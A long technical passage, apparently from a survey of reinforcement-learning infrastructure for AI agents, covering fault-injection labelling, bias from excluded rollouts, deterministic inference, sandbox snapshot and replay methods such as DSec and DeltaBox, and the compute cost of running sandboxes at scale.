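Logging both steps shows whether training needs to teach the agent to look for evidence or to act on it. Labeling these steps automatically is difficult. Automated analyses in *SSCBench* could determine whether an agent had relied on the false information, but were unreliable about when it first did so. An engineer who uses a language model to label the steps should check a sample by hand.

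### Labelling faults and handling the rest

The injector should record every fault it produces, along with the rollout, the call, the plan, the original response and what the agent received. The engineer can then distinguish injected faults from other failures and treat them differently.

| What happened | What the trainer should do |
| --- | --- |
| A labelled fault under a plan that passed the check | Keep the reward |
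| A refusal under the service's own rules, such as a sold-out flight | Keep the reward |
| The agent reached its limit of turns or tokens | Keep the reward |
| The sandbox never started | Start again under the same plan |
| A sandbox or service failed partway through, without a label | Run the rollout again, and leave it out if it fails again |
| The verifier returned no verdict | Grade the saved result again, and leave the rollout out if that fails |

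A sandbox that never starts is the easiest case, because the agent hasn't done anything yet, but it can also be common. In one of Yan and colleagues' four campaigns, only 69.5% of recorded starts produced a sandbox, though this figure exaggerates the losses. In 12 of the 39 runs, there were failures in the system that admits new sandboxes, and every retry was counted as a new start. In the other 27 runs, 99.7% of starts produced a sandbox.

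Yan and colleagues estimate that in another campaign, 91.2% of attempts avoided a sandbox failure, and at least 96.7% of requests did after one retry. If the trainer had scored each failed attempt as zero, it would have penalised nearly 9% of attempts for failures the agent could not influence. Their trainer instead retries recognised infrastructure failures and collects a new rollout if the retries produce no verdict.

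Du and colleagues leave infrastructure failures out of both the advantage calculation and the update. They trained the same model in three agent programs and excluded 2.4% of rollouts with OpenHands SDK, 6.4% with OpenCode and 7.1% with Claude Code. If failures were independent, a 7.1% rate would put at least one failure in about 45% of eight-rollout groups, so discarding every affected group would waste a lot of compute.

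*GLM-5* (2026), which covers a large model trained partly on coding tasks, describes a different way to handle incomplete groups. If more than half of a group's rollouts are valid, the trainer repeats valid ones until the group is full. Otherwise, it drops the group. In the example with one crash, one of the seven remaining rollouts would count twice. If that rollout were a success, the advantages would return to the correct +1 and −1. If it were a failure, they would be +1.29 and −0.77, the same as when the crash is scored as zero, but the crashed rollout itself would no longer be penalised.

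Some accidental faults are silent, so there is no error to label. An older version of Sandman's software could report a failed command as successful. Yan and colleagues reproduced this in all 200 of their test commands, but couldn't establish how often it had happened in training. In other tests, a file editor that read only the first 2,000 lines of a file deleted 655,315 lines across 408 edits. An engineer can detect silent faults by comparing what the service sent with what the agent received, and flagging any difference that the injector didn't record.

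### The bias from leaving rollouts out

Excluding a rollout is harmless only if the agent did not contribute to its failure. Agents often do contribute to timeouts, for example by retrying endlessly, and timeouts account for most of the exclusions with Claude Code in *LEGO-RL*. If the trainer excludes these rollouts, nothing discourages the endless retries, but if it scores every timeout as zero, it also penalises agents that were slow because the servers were busy.

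Fault training makes this bias worse. An agent that correctly waits out a rate limit in real time is more likely to run out of time than one that gives up. If the trainer discards the timed-out rollout, the update loses the behaviour the fault was meant to teach. *GLM-5* also discards rollouts that began under a model version too far behind the current one, so a fault that delays the agent by several minutes may cause the rollout to be discarded for this reason too. A simulated clock avoids most of these waits.

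Memory failures raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) ran the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, at six resource levels. With strict limits, 5.8% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. With three times the specified resources, the rate fell to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. With no limits, the error rate fell to 0.5% and the score was six points higher than under strict limits.

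Much of that gain came from approaches that need a lot of memory. In one task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, although the task could be solved without them. A zero is fair if the deployed agent will have the same memory limit, but not if the sandbox ran out because of a brief spike that the deployment machine would tolerate. Anthropic recommends leaving room for such spikes by setting the guaranteed memory separately from the level at which the system kills the sandbox.

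Comparing exclusion rates under clean and faulty plans can test for bias. If the injector assigns plans at random, failures unrelated to the agent should be equally common under both. A higher exclusion rate under faulty plans means that the faults, or the agent's responses to them, are causing exclusions. Detecting a difference between 4% and 8% takes about 550 rollouts of each kind, which fits within one 2,048-rollout training step.

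An engineer can also calculate the largest effect the exclusions could have on the score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page does this for the 16 of 500 tasks that the research organisation leaves out. If a model solved all the other tasks and none of these, its score would be 3.2 points too high. The likely effect is much smaller, because models had solved 11 of the 16 in earlier runs.

Removing whole tasks also changes what the agent learns from. In six pairs of training runs, Yan and colleagues compared their original setup with one that added the preflight check, reused grading sandboxes and changed authentication. Agents trained with the new setup scored 2.3 points lower on held-out tasks. The check had removed three training tasks, but the other changes were made at the same time, so we can't tell from this experiment whether removing those tasks contributed to the lower score.

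### Why the score alone doesn't reveal the problem

Scores vary too much for an engineer to rely on them to detect faulty rewards. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified and found that the success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. When Anthropic raised the memory on SWE-bench tasks to five times the baseline, the score rose by 1.54 points, an increase that could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of two single runs.

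Infrastructure errors can still distort a comparison. Du and colleagues evaluated four training setups and at first gave a score of zero to tasks lost to failures in the agent program. All four setups started from the same model, yet their initial scores differed by up to 2.4 points. When the team counted only tasks that had run, the difference shrank to 0.8 points. Across the experiment, the correction changed a setup's score by 0.6 to 5.2 points.

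The service that runs the model can fail too. When Epoch AI tested the same open models through different providers, some providers returned rate-limit errors, which substantially lowered the models' scores because the test counted errors as wrong answers. For its public results, Epoch AI normally resolves all errors before it reports a score. In training with injected faults, a rate-limit error from the model's server could look in the logs like an injected 429 from the airline, so the two need separate labels.

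The reasons rollouts end are more informative than the score. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150. The team traced the drop, which looked like a collapse of the model, to a failure in task setup. Only 60 of 172 rollouts had reached the verifier. In another run, all 1,024 rollouts ended after one turn because the software couldn't parse the model's tool calls. An alert on the share of rollouts that reach the verifier would have caught the first failure, and one on the number of turns would have caught the second.

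## Saving, restoring and replaying sandbox state

When a sandbox crashes late in a long rollout, restoring it from a recent saved point wastes less work than starting again. Engineers also return to saved points to find out why an agent failed, or to let several copies of an agent respond to the same fault. How much they have to save depends on which parts of the original run they need to reproduce.

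### Three levels of reproducibility

| Level | What repeats | What it takes | What it is enough for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same observations | The same calls in the same order get the same responses | Stored responses, or a mock with a fixed fault plan and a simulated clock | Checking what the agent saw |
| Same state | Files, databases, clocks and counters match too | A snapshot of everything that can affect a response | Trying a different action from the same point |
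| Same trajectory | The agent also makes the same calls | All of this, plus deterministic model inference | Generating a rollout again from its seed |

Reproducing what the agent observed isn't enough for every purpose. In the example of the two booking timeouts with the same message, a log of past responses can reproduce the message, but if the agent never fetched the itinerary, the log has no record of what the itinerary would have shown.

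For most debugging, an engineer can send the agent's calls, which the trainer has stored, to a restored sandbox without running the model. Deterministic inference matters when the model has to generate its text again, for example to test whether the agent behaved differently because of a change to the fault injector or by chance.

### Why a fixed seed can give a different rollout

A model can produce different texts from the same prompt even with a fixed seed, which makes its random choice of tokens repeatable, or a sampling temperature of zero, which removes the randomness by always taking the most likely token. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a measurement by the company Thinking Machines Lab, in which 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The texts first diverged at the 103rd token.

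Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A model server processes many requests together in a batch, and the batch affects which GPU routines (kernels) the server uses and how they group their additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then differs.

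Batching model requests can connect rollouts that otherwise share nothing. If an injected delay makes one agent request its next turn a second later, the batches containing other agents' requests change, and those agents may act differently. An engineer who changes one rollout's fault plan and reruns all the rollouts can therefore see differences in those whose plans stayed the same.

With batch-invariant inference, a request gets exactly the same output whatever else is in its batch. The simplest method is to use slower kernels that always add in the same order. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 63% slowdown for batch-invariant matrix multiplication. When one request that required determinism joined ten that did not, the throughput of the whole batch fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) found that the extra time for matrix multiplication grew with the length of the sums, to as much as 36.2 times the standard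 kernel's time.

A slow operation slows the whole system by a smaller proportion, because the server also does other work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% after developers integrated batch-invariant kernels into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, wrote its own batch-invariant kernels, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their overhead as minimal.

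Other systems keep most of the fast kernels. *LLM-42* generates text at normal speed, then checks it with a fixed order of additions and rolls back any mismatch. This suits a server where few requests need determinism, but every rollout in a repeatable training run needs it. *CoRun* pads each batch to a fixed size, because most fast kernels give a token the same result at any position in a batch of a given shape.

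In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe that many fast kernels are batch-invariant by themselves, and that the batch affects the output only through which kernel the server chooses. Their software finds the few values that determine this choice and holds them constant. With it, each output token in ordinary serving took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes of the SGLang and vLLM servers.

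Each of three models also generated 512 seeded rollouts, and every rollout repeated exactly under different batches. Throughput was 84% to 92% of normal, so generating the same text would take about 9% to 19% longer. In a related test of SGLang's deterministic mode, seeded rollouts changed when one request in the batch used a different sampling method. An evaluation at temperature zero on the same server could therefore alter training rollouts.

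Exact inference may also make training more stable. The trainer recalculates the probabilities of the tokens in each rollout, usually with different software from the server's. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, 1% to 48% of the ordinary trainer's values matched the server's exactly, while all of their own trainer's values did. In a separate GRPO test, the ordinary run's reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436, while the Detent run's reached 0.843. That test used a recipe already known to collapse, so it doesn't show how often exact matching would keep a training run from collapsing.

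These guarantees hold only for one model on one deployment with one set of fixed values. The rollouts were maths problems without tools, and Xin and colleagues name agent training as their next target. Repeating a whole training run also requires deterministic weight updates. For this, *DeepSeek-V4* gives each processor its own buffer and adds the buffers up in a fixed order, instead of letting processors add to a shared total as they finish.

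### Command-log replay after an interruption

Other work regularly interrupted the training jobs that used DSec, DeepSeek's sandbox platform. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company recovered from these interruptions. In earlier versions of the platform, the agent loop (the program that passes the model's calls to the tools and the results back) ran inside the GPU job. An interruption destroyed the loop, but the sandbox survived on another machine, so it could be ahead of the training framework's saved copy of the rollout.

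In the booking task, the mismatch might look like this:

| Command | In the framework's saved copy? | Already run in the sandbox? | What happens during recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for flights | Yes | Yes | The recorded result comes back |
| Hold a seat | Yes | Yes | The recorded result comes back |
| Confirm the booking | No | Yes | The recorded confirmation comes back |
| Fetch the itinerary | No | No | The command runs normally |

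DSec logged commands and reused the recorded results of completed ones, so commands that were unsafe to repeat did not run twice. Without the log, a restored loop that had already confirmed a booking would confirm it again and might buy a second ticket.

The log helps only if the agent issues the same commands again. If the model regenerates its last turn and books a different flight, the recorded confirmation doesn't match the new request. The engineer therefore needs to save the model's text as well, or make inference deterministic. If a command took effect but its result never reached the log, it is unclear whether the command ran, as with an after-write timeout. The log must also record injected faults, or a recovered agent could receive a confirmation where it first received a 429.

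Starting with DeepSeek-V4.1, the company moved the agent loop out of the interruptible GPU job. An agent sandbox now holds the agent program and its tools, and a separate worker container manages that sandbox. Together they hold the rollout's complete state, so a restarted GPU job reconnects and continues. The framework no longer has to reconcile two records of what happened or replay a command log to recover. Huang and colleagues report that this made failures simpler to handle, but they did not measure the time it saved in their evaluation.

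### A replay with live tools

A replay can also fail because it covers only some of the calls. *NovaFabric* tested ten replays that replaced the model but left the tools live. None contacted a live model, but only two finished within the 300-second limit. The other eight stopped at remote logins and other network steps.

The tools could not have reached the unavailable machines even with more time. The code for replacing tool responses had passed its unit tests, but the replay program never used it. The replay records still listed the tool calls as served from storage, because the software filled that field with the number of calls in the original run. *NovaFabric*'s developer has since corrected the field. Counting each call when it is replaced is more reliable, since a copied total will look right even when nothing was replaced.

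### How DSec pauses sandboxes

When the agent loop runs outside the GPU job, sandboxes survive an interruption to the job but keep occupying memory while no model is available to use them. DeepSeek's training framework therefore uses DSec to pause all of an interrupted job's sandboxes.

DSec pauses a container by freezing all its processes, allowing their memory to move to disk and telling the operating system to reclaim it. To resume the container, DSec starts loading the memory back in advance and unfreezes the processes. For a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, DSec saves the memory and execution state in a snapshot and ends the process that runs the microVM. A new process later restores the snapshot. Both kinds of sandbox resume automatically when the next request arrives.

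A pause can still cause accidental faults if the sandbox follows the machine's clock. During a 40-minute pause, a 20-minute seat hold would expire, and a tool call with a ten-second limit could time out as soon as the sandbox resumed. A mock service in another container might keep running. The simulated clock prevents the hold from expiring if it stops when the agent does, and pausing between tool calls avoids interrupting a request.

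DSec can also save a sandbox's disk changes and start new sandboxes from the saved state, which DeepSeek does to build training environments. An engineer could prepare an airline account that has already reached its rate limit this way, provided the mock stores its counters on disk. Huang and colleagues remove leftover data before saving so that reference answers don't end up in the agent's image, and the fault plan needs to be removed for the same reason.

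### Snapshots and forks in DeltaBox

Engineers can use a snapshot to start several rollouts from the middle of a task. For example, an engineer could save the sandbox just after a booking response is lost, make eight copies and let the agent in each copy decide what to do next. The trainer could then compare eight reactions to the same fault without running the same search eight times. Copying a running sandbox like this is called forking.

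*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a sandbox that saves its files and process memory together. If only one were restored, the two would come from different moments, and a process might hold edits in memory that are no longer on disk. In the paper's software-repair tasks, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files, so the sandbox saves mainly the changes.

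DeltaBox saves files by freezing the filesystem's current writable layer and putting an empty one on top. New edits go into the top layer, and a restore switches back to the older set of layers. DeltaBox saves the process by making a frozen copy, called a template, which shares memory with the running process until one of them changes it. In the background, the Linux tool CRIU writes a durable copy of the process to disk.

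If the template is still in memory, DeltaBox restores the process by copying the template, which takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. If DeltaBox has deleted the template to save memory, it rebuilds the process from the CRIU copy in 9.29 milliseconds and loads most of the memory only when the process needs it. Copying the template also requires the process to have been running a single thread when DeltaBox saved it, so a mock server that handles several requests at once would probably have to be rebuilt from the CRIU copy.

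DeltaBox's developers ran the same kind of workload on other methods:

| Method | Average save | Average restore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaBox, fast path | 11 ms | 2 ms |
| E2B (whole virtual machine) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox (whole virtual machine) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| CRIU with a separate file copy | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| Copying the original files and repeating every action | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

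DeltaBox saves the sandbox's state in 11 milliseconds while the agent waits for the model, so the agent loses no time. Creating up to 64 copies from one template took between 0.55 and 5.1 milliseconds per copy.

Part of this speed comes from weaker isolation. The copies run inside one virtual machine and share its kernel and network proxy, whereas the competing systems give each copy its own machine. A fault that leaves the virtual machine short of memory would therefore affect every copy. DeltaBox also doesn't save the kernel, the proxy or any files outside the task's directory, and it can't undo a write to a remote database.

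DeltaBox has an optional setting that saves memory by skipping the snapshot after commands that only read files, such as `grep` and `cat`. After a restore, it repeats those commands. This would be a mistake for a flight search in a fault-injecting sandbox, even though the search changes no booking, because each search adds to the airline's request count. Repeating three searches could trigger a rate limit that the original rollout never reached.

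### What CRIU does not restore

*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used CRIU to save whole containers, including the browser's memory, while training agents that operate phones and websites. Restoring a container took 2.97 seconds in one environment and 3.21 seconds in the other, compared with 15.7 and 11.3 seconds for repeating ten actions. If each action takes equally long to repeat, restoring is faster from the second or third action onwards. These restores are much slower than DeltaBox's, which rebuild one process inside a virtual machine that is already running.

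CRIU closes the container's network connections during the restore, and each copy has to open new ones. In fault training, the first tool call after a restore could therefore fail with a connection error that isn't in the fault plan, unless the client library hides the error by retrying. Reconnecting can also change which calls fail if faults are injected by a proxy such as Toxiproxy, which selects them separately for each connection.

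Chai and colleagues check that the restored service responds and that the screen and the task's evaluation match those from before the restore. They point out that these checks don't prove that the complete state is the same, or that later behavior will be the same when outside services or delayed events are involved. For example, a pending booking that will go through in five seconds doesn't appear on any screen.

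### When the mock service is not restored

Suppose an engineer can snapshot the agent's sandbox, but the mock airline and the fault injector run outside it. The engineer saves the sandbox after the agent has chosen a flight with five free seats. The fault plan makes the first booking attempt time out after the airline has recorded the booking.

In rollout A, the agent books the flight, gets the timeout, fetches the itinerary and correctly stops. The database now contains one reservation, and the attempt counter is 1. The engineer restores the sandbox for rollout B, where the agent behaves the same way. The strict verifier requires exactly one reservation.

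| What the engineer restored | What B receives when it books | Reservations at the end | B's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox, database and counter | A timeout after the write | 1 | 1 |
| Sandbox and database | A normal confirmation | 1 | 1, but B never met the fault |
| Sandbox and counter | A timeout after the write | 2 | 0 |
| Sandbox only | A normal confirmation | 2 | 0, and B never met the fault |

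B did nothing wrong in any of these cases. If the flight had just one free seat, restoring only the sandbox would cause the opposite error. The mock would return a sold-out response, B would report that it couldn't book, and the verifier would find A's reservation and give B full reward.

The problem gets worse when a whole rollout group starts from the snapshot. If eight equally good agents run one after another against the same unrestored database, the first earns 1 and the other seven earn 0. The first agent's advantage is then +2.65 and each of the others' is −0.38, so the update favours whatever the first agent did. When the agents run in parallel, which one earns the reward depends on which booking and which check come first. The logs would show no crash, and every response would be valid for the state of the database at the time.

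### What one consistent snapshot must contain

A snapshot has to include everything that can affect a later response or the reward:

| Part | What goes wrong if it is missing |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's context and unfinished turn | The agent forgets a call or makes it twice |
| Files and running processes in the sandbox | The agent's tools work from an earlier or later state |
| The mock's database, including login sessions, request counts and idempotency keys | Old bookings remain, or a safe retry buys a second ticket |
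| The simulated clock and the queue of future events | Seat holds expire at the wrong time, and pending bookings disappear |
| The fault plan, its seed, attempt counters and active outages | Faults repeat, move or never occur |
| Client-library state, such as remaining retries | The library hides a different set of faults |
| Stored simulator responses and the state of random generators | The same request gets a different answer |

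To continue with the same trajectory, the engineer also has to record the model version, the sampling state and the inference settings.

All parts of a snapshot have to come from the same moment. If the software copies the attempt counter before a booking and the database after it, each copy can be valid on its own, but the database will include a booking that the counter missed. DeltaBox avoids this problem for files and processes by saving only after the agent has finished an action. It makes the snapshot available only when every part is ready, and after a restore it lets the agent continue only when the files and process are both in place. To extend this procedure to the mock, a fault-injecting sandbox can stop accepting calls, freeze the simulated clock, save every part under one identifier and then continue.

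The sandbox can save a snapshot while bookings are still pending, as long as the snapshot includes the queue. Waiting for the bookings to finish would remove the uncertainty that an after-write timeout should create.

The simplest design keeps the mock's records, clock, event queue and fault counters in one SQLite file. The mock can then update a reservation and its attempt counter in a single transaction, and SQLite's backup function can copy everything together. Wang and colleagues' environments average 129 records, so the copy should take little time or space. The file should be in a separate container that the agent can't reach, with its snapshot linked to the sandbox's by the shared identifier. With everything in one microVM, a single save captures more, but it takes about a second at the speeds of the whole-machine systems above.

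A useful test is to run the same scripted calls on the original and the restored copy. The script should trigger the next planned fault, retry the failed call, let a seat hold expire and fetch the itinerary. The engineer compares every response and then the two databases, because a missing counter or event may not show up until one of those calls.

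## Compute and throughput cost at training scale

Once one sandbox works and can return to a saved state, a training system has to create, run and delete thousands like it. Each sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model, so its cost depends mainly on the memory and processors it holds while waiting. Injected faults lengthen that wait and add model turns.

### From request to deletion

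Yan and colleagues measured each stage of the sandbox lifecycle in Sandman, Amazon's sandbox service. Over two weeks, Sandman created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 runs that trained coding agents. About 60% of the sandboxes only graded finished work, because the trainer tests each patch in a separate sandbox and sometimes in two. A booking task can avoid these extra sandboxes because its verifier only has to read the mock's database.

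A request first goes through admission. Sandman runs on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a cluster, and every sandbox needs the cluster's approval, a machine with room and a network address. Demand is very uneven. One group of runs averaged 1.8 requests a second but sent 132 in one second when two runs started together. Spare machines don't help if a shared service falls behind. In one test of 1,000 new sandboxes, Kubernetes's default placement put up to 65 on the same machine, and 254 of the 1,000 failed to get an address on the first attempt. When the team spread the sandboxes out to at most three per machine, none failed.

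The machine then needs the task's image, which contains the files and software for that task. Median creation time was 4.1 seconds on machines that already had the image and 17.4 seconds on those that had to download it.

After that, the sandbox mostly waits for the model's next action, which took up 74% to 91% of its lifetime in sampled rollouts. A typical sandbox reserves two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory. In a sample across users, sandboxes used on average 10.5% of their reserved processor time and 1.9% of their reserved memory. One of Amazon's machine types has enough processors for 46 typical sandboxes but enough memory for only 21, so reserved memory limits how many fit, even though almost all of it is unused.

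Tool calls use the processor in short bursts, and each one has a fixed overhead. A command that does nothing took 2.0 milliseconds in Sandman, compared with 14.3 in agent-sandbox and 203.5 in OpenSandbox, both open-source systems. Over 150 commands, OpenSandbox's overhead adds up to about half a minute. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned Sandman, their own system, more than the other two.

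Sandboxes take little compute to delete but can waste a lot if left running. In a stress test of an earlier version of Sandman, callers cancelled requests that the cluster had already accepted. Those sandboxes started anyway, while retries created more. At least 4,181 sandboxes ended up running without an agent, and the incident wasted up to 1,347 GPU-hours. Fault training makes such cancellations more likely, because a rollout that stalls on an injected fault may exceed its time limit. Sandman now tracks every accepted request and deletes the sandbox even if the caller has cancelled.

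### What Sandman adds to the GPU bill

Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. At the list prices they used, one Nvidia B200 GPU costs about $20 an hour. A sandbox costs about 10 cents an hour when priced by its share of a machine's processors, or 20 cents when priced by its share of the memory.

Sandbox failures can cost as much as the sandboxes. Across the 122 runs, the recorded sandbox incidents wasted at most 324 to 473 of 21,407 GPU-hours, or about 2%. The count is incomplete because most incidents have no GPU-hour record.

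The GPUs also lose time waiting for rollouts. Sandman's trainer is asynchronous, so some GPUs, called the learner, update the model from finished rollout groups while others generate new rollouts. Even so, the learner spent 65% to 78% of its time waiting for data in three groups of runs. To find out how much of this waiting sandboxes caused, Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 learner steps, identified the rollout that ended each wait and measured what had delayed it.

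| Cause of delay | Share of learner time |
| --- | --- |
| Getting a sandbox for the rollout | At most 0.9% |
| Getting a new grading sandbox | 4.5–6.8% |
| Getting a grading sandbox from a warm pool | 1–2% |
| Getting a grading sandbox from a pool with a low size limit | 13.3% |
| Running one test suite | 8–11% |
| Running up to two test suites | 38% |

A warm pool keeps sandboxes running before they are needed. In three pairs of training runs, it cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but the idle sandboxes raised total reserved processor-hours to 2.46 times the original level. Runs with the pool took 9.4% less time to reach step 24, but in two pairs most of the difference came from a much shorter first step, which can't be attributed to the pool. After the first step, the average step was 8.7 seconds shorter, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.4 seconds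 shorter to 21 seconds longer, so the experiment doesn't establish a lasting speedup.

At the list prices, the pool added $20 to $40 to a run whose GPUs cost very roughly $400. To break even, it would have to shorten the run by 5% to 10%, or 8 to 16 seconds per step. Deleting idle sandboxes after 300 seconds instead of 2,100 would make the pool more likely to pay for itself. In simulations with recorded demand, that change halved the idle time, and the pool still served at least 94.5% of requests.

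A sandbox pool that is too small can be worse than no pool. With a limit of 32 sandboxes and slow replacement, half the gradings waited for a new sandbox, typically for 38.6 seconds.

### Why Amazon reserves resources and DeepSeek overcommits them

Sandman guarantees each sandbox its full share of processors and memory. DeepSeek's DSec overcommits both, allocating more than its machines have because few sandboxes use their full share at once. Huang and colleagues report that one unit of about 160 machines, with 30,000 processor cores and 250 terabytes of memory, runs up to about 380,000 sandboxes at a time. That is roughly 13 per core, with about 660 megabytes of memory each. If every sandbox reserved 8 GiB, as a typical one does in Sandman, the same memory would hold only about 29,000.

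Processors are easy to share, because about 90% of DSec's sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request. Memory is harder to share, because an idle sandbox keeps its programs and files in memory. The median container lasts 17.4 minutes, and 1% last more than three hours. DSec's microVMs can share one cached copy of the files they have in common, which lowered peak memory use by 40.2% in a test. The platform also reclaims memory that microVMs no longer use.

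Overcommitment can cause accidental faults. When Huang and colleagues ran a chess-playing agent on a machine where other work took up half the capacity, each move took 45.2% longer. Giving the other work a lower priority barely helped, because that work could still run on the same physical core as the agent. Keeping it off the agent's cores limited the slowdown to 17.3%. With a 45.2% slowdown, a flight search that normally needs seven seconds of processor time would exceed a ten-second limit, and the agent would get a timeout that isn't in the fault plan.

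Yan and colleagues don't explain why they reserve resources, but their setup suggests several reasons. Processor limits changed the verdicts on some of their coding tasks, so a sandbox with less capacity than expected could produce a wrong reward. Sandman also shares its cluster with other teams and has no privileged software on each machine to reclaim memory. Giving up reservations would save little, since the sandboxes cost at most 4% as much as the GPUs. DeepSeek gains more from not reserving memory, because reserving 8 GiB for each of 380,000 sandboxes would take about 2,100 machines instead of 160.

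An engineer who injects faults on an overcommitted platform should first run the tasks without faults and count the timeouts. If there are many, the mock and any tool with a short time limit need guaranteed processor time. Faults injected at the host also need strict limits, because a fault that uses up a machine's memory could disturb more than 2,000 other sandboxes.

### Loading only the files a task reads

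DSec's images and task files took up more than 130 terabytes in one week, far more than one machine can store. Reuse was also low, as half of the container images served three sandboxes or fewer within a job. Downloading whole images is wasteful because sampled containers read only 4% to 13% of their image data.

DSec therefore keeps images on a shared file system and fetches parts of them only as sandboxes read them. Huang and colleagues tested this with 8,192 containers on ten machines. The workload took about 35 minutes, the same as when every machine already had all its images. Downloading complete images first took 1.71 times as long and wrote more than twice as much data to each machine's disk. But on-demand loading poses a risk for fault training, because a tool call that seems local may have to wait for a file to arrive over the network.

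DSec also builds each environment from separate layers for the operating system, the task's files and shared tools. In another test, a workload took 45 minutes when sandboxes mounted prebuilt layers, compared with 79 minutes when every sandbox unpacked an archive. An engineer could put the tool wrappers and the proxy's certificate in one layer, so that changing either would mean rebuilding that layer rather than the more than 100,000 task environments that DSec served in a week.

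### Containers, microVMs and lighter sandboxes

Containers start quickly and are easy to pack densely, but they share an operating-system kernel. At DeepSeek, an agent that searched every file from the root directory triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Such a crash ends every rollout that shares the kernel, and an agent would see a lost connection at best. DeepSeek limits the damage by running its containers inside larger virtual machines.

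A microVM has its own kernel, so a kernel crash affects only one sandbox. It needs more memory than a container, and DSec has run up to 800 microVMs on a machine, compared with 3,200 containers. On many cloud machines, microVMs also require nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another).

MicroVMs don't always start more slowly than containers. In Yan and colleagues' tests, CubeSandbox restored a microVM from a saved copy in 0.08 seconds, while Sandman took 2.2 seconds to create a somewhat larger container. But 123 of 603 first commands in CubeSandbox needed a retry because the system handed over sandboxes before they were ready. In fault training, each such failure would be an accidental fault on the agent's first tool call.

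gVisor is a compromise that places a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between a container and the machine's own kernel. It only partly supports the packet filter behind Sandman's outbound guard, and Yan and colleagues haven't measured its cost.

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each rollout its own directory instead of a container, and Linux hides all files outside that directory. The directory contains a copy of the code and the Python packages for the task. On one machine with 128 sandboxes, preparing a sandbox took 23.6 seconds, compared with 88.9 for a container. The stored environments took up 5% to 15% as much space as those for containers. Models trained with the two methods scored about the same.

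This advantage disappears on an overloaded machine. With 256 sandboxes on one machine, preparation took 116 seconds and complete rollouts took 551 seconds, compared with 431 for containers. Spreading the sandboxes over two machines cut preparation to 21 seconds. The isolation is also weaker, and Yuan and colleagues advise against using it for code that may be malicious. The sandboxes' network controls are less flexible than those of containers, which could make it harder to force all traffic through a fault-injecting proxy.

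The type of sandbox also affects how many unplanned timeouts an agent encounters. Containers averaged 0.8 to 0.9 60-second timeouts per rollout, and SWE-MiniSandbox averaged 0.3 to 0.4. Some of these may be due to slow commands rather than slow sandboxes. Injecting one timeout into every rollout would roughly double the total with containers and quadruple it with SWE-MiniSandbox.

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared containers, Kubernetes, cloud virtual machines and a commercial hosted sandbox. For a minimal task, the virtual machine took up to 110 times as long to start as the hosted sandbox. When the task included copying a repository and running tests, the ratio fell to 1.9. All five authors work for Daytona, which provides hosted sandboxes, so the finding that a hosted sandbox starts fastest needs independent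 confirmation.

Over 150 actions, excluding the model's time, the slowest option took 42.5 seconds and the fastest 23.4. Graviet and colleagues calculate that this difference adds up to 5,316 hours over a million rollouts. At 10 to 20 cents an hour, that costs only $530 to $1,060. The difference per rollout is less than 2% of a 17.4-minute sandbox lifetime.

### What an injected delay costs

Two injected timeouts that each take 30 real seconds add about 6% to that 17.4-minute life. To see what this means in a very large run, consider the figures in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The AI company Reflection used 10,500 GPUs to generate more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, or about 41 per second. If each rollout had needed a sandbox for 17.4 minutes, about 43,000 sandboxes would have been open at any moment. Delays would raise that number:

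| Real delay in every rollout | Increase in sandbox life | Extra sandboxes open at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 seconds (a slow response) | 1.4% | 620 |
| 37 seconds (a rate limit) | 3.5% | 1,500 |
| 60 seconds (two timeouts) | 5.7% | 2,500 |
| One hour (the wait in the 429 standard's example) | 345% | 149,000 |

At Sandman's prices, the extra minute costs at most a third of a cent per rollout, but the model turns that follow a fault cost much more. In Amazon's runs, each GPU-hour supported 3.3 to 3.75 hours of rollouts, so a 17.4-minute rollout used about five GPU-minutes, worth about $1.65. Reflection's totals suggest a similar figure, about four GPU-minutes per rollout.

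Suppose a rollout normally has 40 turns, and after each timeout the agent uses one turn to check the itinerary and another to resend the booking. The two timeouts then add four turns, or 10%. If GPU time rises in proportion, the extra turns cost about 16 cents, about 50 times the cost of the wait. A simulated clock removes the wait but not the extra turns, which the agent needs to practise recovering.

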